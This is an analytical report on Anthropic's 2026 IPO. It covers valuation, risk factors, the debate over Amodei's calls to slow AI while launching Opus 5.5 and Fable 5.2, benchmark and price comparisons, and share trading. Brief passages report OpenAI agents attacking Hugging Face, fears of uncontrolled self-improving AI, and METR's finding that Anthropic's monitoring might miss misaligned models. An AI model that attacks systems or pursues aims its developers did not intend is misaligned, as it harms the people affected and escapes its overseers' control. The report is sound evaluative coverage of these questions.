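Some of the commercial risks have little to do with OpenAI. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users. Nolan also reports that an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If the same share applied to the first half, that was about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Anthropic stands to lose such income when it enforces those policies, however good its models are.

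Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers include anything that might go wrong, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue the company for hiding it. Anthropic's risk factors run to 94 pages, and the statement about advanced models would probably have been in the S-1 even without Astra. The spending figures are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities. In the first half, it spent at least two and a half times as much on research and other computing as on serving customers.

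### Markets and politics

The price of an IPO also depends on market conditions, which no product can change. Anthropic (2026) stated in June, when it filed confidentially, that the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors". Companies routinely include such a phrase, but the valuation method makes the price very sensitive to those conditions. If shares in Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX fell by 20% and bankers cut Anthropic's multiple by the same proportion, a $1.4 trillion valuation would drop by $280 billion without any change at Anthropic. That is twice the loss in the illustration where expected revenue falls by 10%.

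Such a fall was quite possible. Wang noted in August that worries about AI spending had already caused several popular technology stocks to drop, including some in Anthropic's comparison group. David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments told her that Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation, but added, "I just wonder if it would stay there over time". He also questioned whether AI raises productivity enough to justify such prices.

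The fall in the expected valuation in October suggests that a new model could not raise the listing price much on its own. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for about three weeks when Anthropic showed investors its third-quarter figures, including the slower growth. Dotson, citing Reuters, reports that the valuation under discussion then fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and Parekh gives a range of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. If investors still expected $195 billion of revenue in 2028, a fall to $1.5 trillion means they cut the multiple from 10.3 to 7.7.

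These numbers come from conversations with investors, not trades, and they varied a lot. In the week of the public filing, Tully still gave $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. It is also hard to separate the effects of products and results in the October drop, since Anthropic may have grown more slowly partly because customers disliked its summer models. If so, better models in July would have done more for the price than a launch in September could.

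Political risk was unusually high for a company about to list. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists a dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks Anthropic described to investors. In June, Axios had cited a possible presidential order requiring AI companies to share new models with regulators before release, and growing public discontent with AI.

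Axios also thought some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider more than its shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board and the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Buyers of the ordinary shares could not force the company to put profit first, whichever models it released.

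The data firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a score of 8.2 out of 10 in June, based on five factors. A new model would most directly affect two of them, revenue quality (25% of the score) and the durability of the company's competitive advantage (20%). Governance, efficient use of capital and independence in computing made up the other 55%. The score is not a price, and the weights are one firm's judgment, but they give some sense of how much an investor might consider besides the latest model.

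A launch could still have been worthwhile. Anthropic controlled when it released a model, unlike interest rates or SpaceX's share price. Even a small effect on a valuation above $1 trillion could be worth billions of dollars, and if the model was nearly ready, releasing it before the IPO would have cost little extra.

A launch could also add to the political risk. If the government objected to a new model in the weeks before the IPO, as it had to Fable 5 in June, investors would have to value Anthropic without knowing whether it could sell its best product.

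## Launching a model after calling for a slowdown

Anthropic also had to consider its reputation for caution. Six days before Reuters reported the possible launch, Amodei had written in an essay: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Wang and colleagues thought a launch would test whether the company could defend its market against OpenAI and still keep its safety-first identity. Amodei had asked for less in the essay than that line suggests, so a launch would not necessarily have contradicted it.

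### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own.

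He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
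3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals. He also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Anthropic could therefore release a new model in September if it had taken that time and an outside evaluator had confirmed it.

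Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

The essay was still a change of position. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown practically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel describes Anthropic's promise on evaluators as the first time an AI lab has committed to act without waiting for the others, though he calls the measures modest.

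People at OpenAI said similar things. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) on 6 September quoted Jakub Pachocki, one of its senior researchers, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Altman responded to the essay on the day it appeared. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.

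### The charge of inconsistency

The best-argued criticism came out the day before the Reuters report, so it concerns the IPO and not the new model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that each of its proposals would benefit Anthropic. A launch meant to protect the IPO from a rival would fit his description very well.

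Jacob Coxon made a more serious charge, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing towards AI that improves itself. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Cancelling one launch would not have addressed his complaint, which was about what Anthropic builds.

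Others were suspicious of the timing. In June, days after filing confidentially for its IPO, Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how powerful they are. Anthropic had called for a slowdown at least twice while preparing to sell shares. The overlap could be a coincidence, since the preparations took about half the year.

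*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race to build the biggest models, at a cost of billions, may not be the best sales pitch. If every company slowed down, each could spend less on research without falling behind. That would have suited Anthropic, where people were debating how soon to make a profit. The essay and the launch therefore don't conflict commercially, because a new model helps Anthropic compete now and a joint slowdown would make competing less expensive. A policy that is good for Anthropic's profits can also be right.

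Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the companies, without a system of government approvals. He had identified the awkward part of Amodei's position, which is that a company that believes AI is advancing too fast can slow its own work without anyone's permission.

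### Whether one company slowing down would help

Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) takes this quotation from the journalist Jason Hiner and doubts that Amodei's measures match the risk he describes.

The effect of a lone pause depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The best model in the world stays the same for two months. Then the rival overtakes, and by the end of the pause it is four months ahead. The pause gives the world two extra months at most, and almost no extra time if the two companies start out level.

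By this reasoning, Astra weakened the case for Anthropic to hold back, because OpenAI had roughly caught up by mid-September. A pause would have been worth more in early summer, when Anthropic had a bigger lead and more to lose.

Amodei also wants to stay in front because he believes a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer habits, as he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then take more interest in those practices. Altman's promise to copy the embedded evaluators is a good example of this influence, although making it required little of OpenAI.

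However, the two-month lead example assumes that the rival works at the same speed whatever the leader does. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The Reuters report describes this effect, if its sources were right about the motive. OpenAI released Astra, and Anthropic considered releasing a model in response. If OpenAI reacts to Claude in the same way, each launch speeds up the next, and a company that held back would also slow its rival a little, though nobody has measured by how much.

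A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown but refuse to go first, just as a government can support mutual disarmament but keep its own weapons. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. If Anthropic and OpenAI were in that position, a launch would not have contradicted the essay.

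But this defence also makes the essay weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the others agreed, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma loses nothing by calling for cooperation. Anthropic could have given stronger evidence by making a specific offer, such as to hold its next leading model for three months if OpenAI did the same. The timing was good, because Altman had just agreed in public that the industry needed to pace itself.

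US antitrust law may have prevented Anthropic from agreeing on a slowdown with its competitors, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. Amodei presumably had this in mind when he called some kinds of coordination legally challenging. Anthropic would then need the government's help, which could take years. Most of the slowdown he called for depended on political institutions, which he considered far too slow. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

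### Releasing a finished model and training a stronger one

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of models, while a launch only changes who can use a model that already exists. The danger he stressed most, AI that builds better AI, arises inside the company, where researchers can use an unreleased model to develop its successor just as well as a released one.

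Some of Anthropic's critics draw the same distinction. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, replied to Amodei's June essay that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. On that view, cancelling the September launch would have done little about the worst risks. It would have reduced the chance that customers misused the model, and perhaps made OpenAI feel less hurried.

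The distinction is less convincing because revenue from one model helps pay for the next. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 40% of its revenue on computing for research, training and other work besides serving customers. If a new model brought in an extra $1 billion and the company kept to that proportion, about $400 million would go to such work. Some of this would pay for safety research, to which Amodei says Anthropic devotes "a substantial fraction" of its efforts, but much of it would go toward making later models more capable.

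Anthropic already had more than $120 billion in cash. It did not need the income from one launch to pay for the following year's research, so extra sales alone would probably not have changed how fast it worked.

Releasing a single finished model does not speed up AI development much, but a higher share price could matter more. Anthropic had signed computing contracts worth several times its cash, and it would have to keep raising or earning money to honour them. If a launch persuaded investors that the company was still ahead, Anthropic could sell its shares for more and sign further contracts on better terms. A model released to support the listing price would then help pay for stronger ones even if few customers bought it. A company that funds its training by selling models and shares therefore cannot keep releasing models for long without also speeding up development.

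### What Anthropic had promised to do alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, more than six months before Astra's release, so Astra cannot have been the reason for that decision.

The February decision makes Anthropic's position look more consistent. By September the company had refused for months to stop alone, so people who had followed it should not have expected the essay to delay a launch. But Anthropic had also given up the one promise that could have forced a delay regardless of what OpenAI did. Amodei's claim in the essay that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" would have been easier to believe if the company had kept that promise.

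Anthropic told investors much the same in the S-1. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will adopt the rest of Amodei's plan only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would launch models when it made commercial sense. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in an S-1, so the filing is probably a better guide to Anthropic's plans than the essay.

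That leaves the evaluators as the main thing Anthropic promised in September to do by itself. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are enormous. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay to end up applying for those jobs. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

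Amodei named METR, a non-profit, as a possible evaluator. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR is short of staff and not really independent, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. If so, METR could warn that a launch is premature but could not stop it.

Evaluators without power can still be useful if they see things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. Someone with an employee's access could learn what Anthropic had omitted, and investors and regulators might then act on it.

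Opus 5.5, Anthropic's first new model after the essay, probably launched in September without the full confirmation that Amodei had just recommended. Anthropic released it ten days after the essay, which left very little time to bring in a team, give it access and let it examine how the company had trained the model. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. Outside testers may have seen Opus 5.5 in other ways.

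### What a safety evaluation could change

A bad result in the safety evaluation that Reuters mentioned could delay a release by days if engineers only had to adjust a filter, or by much longer if they had to retrain the model. It could also limit who got the model first, as with Mythos and Astra.

None of this can happen unless the evaluation can find the problem. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined how well Anthropic could do that. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way was low.

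METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If a model is safe because it is weak, each stronger model is a little less safe, and at some point Anthropic needs a different argument for safety. Competition, including the pressure to answer Astra, pushes the company to release the models for which the old argument works least well. A good result in September would have been only moderately reassuring if the tests might have missed the problem. METR's judgment concerned July, so it does not establish whether Opus 5.5 was safe.

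The review also bears on the dispute about METR. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator captured by Anthropic would probably not have published that finding in the month before the IPO. The review doesn't answer Gyges's complaint about authority, because Anthropic remained free to ignore the review.

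### The November statement and Amodei's second essay

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

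The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Both groups can agree that Anthropic's words and actions don't match but disagree about which it should change. The number of signatures is therefore stronger evidence that many people thought Anthropic was inconsistent than that they supported any particular remedy.

Twelve days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which answers much of the charge, whether or not he wrote it for that purpose. He acknowledges "a real tension" between leading the industry and speeding it up, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing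 the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei now wanted laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of frontier development. As a first step towards the limit on self-improvement, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

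This did restrict Anthropic's own research, and the company adopted it without waiting for OpenAI. But the delay was very small. At two weeks each, Anthropic would have to train 26 such models to gain one year, and Amodei had hoped for a year or two in total. The effective delay was even shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the two weeks.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the September proposal to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He later corrected the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes there that Anthropic might need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

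Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition permitted. Lifland thus disputes Anthropic's claim that stopping first achieves little, because he thinks a pause could help bring about the joint agreement Amodei says he wants.

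The 14-day rule would not have delayed the launch of a model like the one Reuters described. The rule restricts what Anthropic's researchers may do with a new model, and customers could start using the model on the first day.

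## What Anthropic released and how its shares sold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the Reuters report. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and started presenting its offering to investors the next day. On 17 November, the day before Anthropic set its share price, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

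| Release | Date | After the Reuters report | From the public S-1 (26 October) | From the start of the roadshow (10 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4 days | 34 days before | 49 days before |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 52 days | 14 days after | 1 day before |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 60 days | 22 days after | 7 days after |

### Which model the sources meant

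Neither Anthropic nor the coverage of the two Claude releases identified either one as the model Reuters had described. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) does not mention the agency's story from four days earlier. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) calls the November models "the company's answer to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra", but does not connect them with the September discussions or cite anyone at Anthropic on the motive.

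Opus 5.5 is somewhat more likely. One source told Wang and colleagues that Anthropic was evaluating the safety of its next model, and Opus 5.5 was the next one it released. Anthropic also had outside evaluators, including METR, test Opus 5.5 before the launch, so on 18 September some of that testing was probably still going on or had just finished.

On the other hand, a company has usually settled on a release four days beforehand, so "considering" would be an odd word for one that close. Discussions about balancing spending against profit make more sense for a model that was weeks away, and Fable was the line that competed directly with Astra. The sources may also have meant Anthropic's plans for the whole autumn.

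Knowing which model it was would not show that Astra caused the release. Opus 5.5 came out 19 days after Astra, which is far too little time to train a large model but enough to change a launch date or a price. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, according to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), so Anthropic had probably started work on it before Astra appeared.

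Both releases also came at about the usual interval. Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 by about two months, and Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra almost eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic would probably have released a model before a November listing even without Astra.

Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic another reason to update Fable. The new Opus matched Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much per token, so for seven weeks many customers had little reason to pay for Anthropic's most expensive public model.

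### How the models compared with Astra

The scores below, in per cent, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline part (computer use) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 31.4 | 41.4 |
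| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 41.3 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6 | 58.7 | 52.6 | 68.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

Fable 5.2 beat Astra on all seven tests. Opus 5.5, which costs 40% as much per token as Astra, beat it on five, two of them narrowly. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, but its figures for Astra on AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam match those OpenAI published in September.

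The most surprising result is in computer use, where Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Astra on this later version of the test OpenAI had used at Astra's launch. If that is right, Anthropic was already selling a model at least as good as Astra at computer use, Astra's main selling point, when investors started to worry about Astra. Investors could not have known this from OpenAI's launch table, which had no computer-use score for Fable 5.1.

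Artificial Analysis ranked both new Claude models first when they came out. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus ranked first in September, and TrustList lists Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Intelligence Index on 10 November, first among 74 models. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had come out in limited release on 28 October, scored 59.

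Forlini reports Anthropic's claim that other leading models had missed one in six of the confirmed software bugs that Mythos 5.2 found for a security company Anthropic did not name. OpenAI had released its own security model, GPT-6 Cyber, a few days earlier.

OpenAI regained the lead on some tests within eight days. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, so the new score would be about 77%, slightly above Fable 5.2's. OpenAI also claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that a fallback model had answered.

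### What the models cost

Anthropic cut Fable's API prices by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI then launched GPT‑6.2 Astra at the same prices (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), ending Anthropic's eight-day advantage on basic rates.

Fable 5.2 kept a smaller price advantage on rereading text, at $0.20 per million tokens compared with $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The long programming job that cost $13.50 on GPT-6 Astra and $6.75 on Fable 5.1 would cost $5.40 on Fable 5.2 and $3.60 on Opus 5.5. It would cost about $7.20 on GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI also cut its charge for storing text by 20%. These figures assume that each model uses the same number of tokens.

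The number of tokens a model uses can affect the cost of a task much more than the price per token. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra got its better result on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost. The two models have the same basic rates, so nearly all of that difference must come from how many tokens they used.

The comparison also depends on the effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. A company that tests a rival's model at maximum effort can therefore make it look almost seven times as expensive as it would at high effort. OpenAI's 5% figure may be accurate for the runs it compared but could still mislead customers who would use Fable at a lower setting.

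Digital Matters found that the 40% saving Anthropic promised for Opus 5.5 held at the default effort, but that the new model cost more than the old one at maximum effort. On FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $12.82 per task, nearly twice as much as Fable 5.2 at high effort, for almost the same score.

### How customers responded

The first reactions came from customers Anthropic had picked. Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, said that in a few days Fable 5.2 had finished projects that his team had spent weeks on with other models. A tester of Opus 5.5 moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. These accounts show what the models can do at their best, but not how often they perform that well.

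Anthropic's revenue is better evidence. Its annualised run rate was $65 billion at the end of July. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rate was roughly $71 billion in late September and about $81 billion at the end of October. It therefore rose by about $6 billion in the two months before Opus 5.5 and by about $10 billion in the month or so after it.

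The timing of the growth is consistent with a successful launch of Opus 5.5, and the growth is more impressive because the model was cheaper than the one it replaced. But customers were also returning from their summer holidays, and the businesses in Ramp's data hardly increased their spending on Claude in October. Most of the growth must have come from customers that Ramp does not cover well, such as large enterprises, which may have signed their contracts before Opus 5.5 came out.

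Investors had much less evidence about Fable 5.2. It had been on sale for nine days when Anthropic priced its shares, so they had to judge it from test scores and early opinions.

### From the price range to the first day of trading

On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced plans to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The top price would value the company at about $1.4 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that could be created from options and convertible claims. In September, investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation.

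Eight days later Anthropic set the price at $83, $5 above the range, and sold more shares than it had planned. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50. They fell for much of the day and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price.

They were below the IPO price by the fourth trading day. A fully diluted count of about 18 billion shares gives these values:

| Date | Price per share | Fully diluted value |
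|---|---|---|
| 10 November, price range | $70 to $78 | $1.26 to $1.40 trillion |
| 18 November, IPO price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $1.65 trillion |

Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $18 billion to the company's value. Anthropic had sold only about 6% of its fully diluted shares to the public, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers determined the value of the rest.

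Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, up 17% from the IPO price, and news reports valued the company at $1.3 trillion. That valuation implies about 13.4 billion shares, which are the ones that already existed. The figure of about $1.5 trillion from the day before, based on the IPO price, was higher because it also counted about 4.6 billion shares that could be issued later.

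Both share counts are valid. The lower one leaves out shares that employees and noteholders are likely to receive, and the higher one includes options as if their holders paid nothing for the stock. A comparison over time only makes sense if it uses the same count throughout.

### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the sale's total value range from $64.4 billion to $93.5 billion, mainly because they describe different stages of the sale. Nolan gave the lowest figure on 10 November, for 825 million shares at the top of the price range. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported roughly $81 billion for the about 980 million shares that Anthropic and existing shareholders sold at $83.

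The highest figure, $93.5 billion, includes $12.2 billion from an option that companies usually grant to the banks handling an IPO, which lets them buy up to 15% more shares at the IPO price. Here that was about 147 million shares, and the other $81.3 billion came from the shares sold without the option. Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) confirms the total and that the banks used the option.

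Both figures have been called a record, even though Reuters puts SpaceX's June offering at $85.7 billion. That number probably includes SpaceX's own option. Without the options, Anthropic's $81 billion would exceed SpaceX's roughly $75 billion.

These totals exclude a separate sale in which seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price. Including that sale, investors paid about $119.5 billion. Some of that money went to existing shareholders who sold stock. The original plan was for them to sell 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion at $83 each.

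### Whether a new model moved the price

Anthropic's shares did not trade until ten days after Fable 5.2 came out, so nobody can compare market prices before and after the release of either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The estimates that investors gave to journalists are a poor substitute. They had already fallen in October despite the launch of Opus 5.5, and the day after the Fable launch Anthropic chose a valuation range that ended at $1.4 trillion. The new models did not stop the decline, though it might have been larger without them.

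The $70 to $78 price range is hard to interpret because Anthropic and its banks knew about Fable 5.2 before the public did and may already have allowed for it. If they had not, its effect would appear in the price rise during the roadshow. The final price was $9 above the middle of the range, a difference worth about $160 billion. Fable 5.2 could account for some of that, but banks often start with a low range to attract orders and raise the price when the orders arrive, with or without a new product.

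GPT-6.2 Astra is a more useful test of how much investors cared about who had the best model. The day before Anthropic set its share price, OpenAI matched Fable's price and claimed better results at a small fraction of the cost. If investors cared a lot, this was a bad time to ask them for more money, but Anthropic still sold about 155 million more shares than planned, at a price above its range. Investors had probably placed most of their orders by then, and many may have expected a new OpenAI model that autumn, but they could still have reduced their orders overnight.

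The best publicity for Claude came on 20 November, the second day of trading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day, a Saturday. At Monday's close, the shares were at about $87.50, 10% lower than before the proof came out.

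The stock market was falling on the Friday, which could have hidden a small benefit to Anthropic's share price. On the Monday, AI-related stocks rallied but Anthropic's did not. Investors may have reasoned that a proof in pure mathematics brings in hardly any revenue, or they may have had other concerns that day.

Anthropic's share price also moved too much for a modest effect to be visible. The company's fully diluted value fell by about $260 billion between the first trade and the first close, and the shares lost an average of 5% to 6% a day over the next three sessions. With daily moves that large, a single piece of news would have had to change the company's value by more than about 12%, or $180 billion, to stand out clearly. A new model could easily have added $50 billion without the gain being detectable in these prices.

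If a model helped the listing, it most likely did so through sales. Anthropic published the $10 billion increase in its run rate on the first day of the roadshow. If Opus 5.5 was responsible for some of that increase, it gave the company a good answer to questions about its weak third quarter, and buyers would have paid for faster growth without necessarily thinking about the model.

### Other causes

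Technology shares were falling before the roadshow began, and sold off sharply on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Nolan reports that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% that week and lost nearly $2.5 trillion in a single session. She attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' gains would bring stricter regulation and more scrutiny of data centres. Uncertainty about the leadership of Nvidia, one of Anthropic's main partners, also made investors nervous. Anthropic had just published its third-quarter results, which showed slower growth and higher costs.

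The wider market probably explains only part of the gap between $2 trillion and $1.4 trillion. By the week of the listing, the S&P 500 was in a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its peak. A 10% fall would take $200 billion off a $2 trillion valuation, a third of the gap. Shares in fast-growing companies usually fall more than the market, and perhaps few investors would ever have paid a price based on the $2 trillion valuation.

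Several things supported the price despite the market, including $26 billion from business partners that had agreed to pay whatever the IPO price turned out to be. Google and Nvidia also supply Anthropic with chips, so they had a commercial reason to want it well funded. Their purchase is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary investors thought the shares were worth.

Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports strong demand and says that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual (retail) investors. That would be about 196 million shares, or $16 billion at the IPO price. Some of these investors may well have bought shares because they use Claude, but that would not show that they were reacting to its latest version.

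Anthropic was also the only leading AI developer that sold nothing but AI and had publicly traded shares. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. Until OpenAI's planned listing in 2027, investors who wanted shares in a leading AI-only company could buy only Anthropic's, regardless of which company had the better model in November.

The way IPOs work probably caused part of the later fall. Underwriters normally sell the extra 15% of shares in the IPO before they own them. If the price then falls below the IPO price, they can buy those shares on the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they use their option to get the shares from the company instead. Anthropic's underwriters used their option, so the market lacked about $12 billion of possible buying when the shares fell to $83.

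Anthropic also allowed some employees and early shareholders to sell part of their holdings from the first day, though companies usually forbid such sales for some months after an IPO. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the underwriters on the day after the debut. Each sale was worth just over $280 million, or about $83 a share, below the last closing price of $97.17. They were more likely carrying out an arrangement from the IPO than betting that the price would fall.

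### What investors and analysts credited

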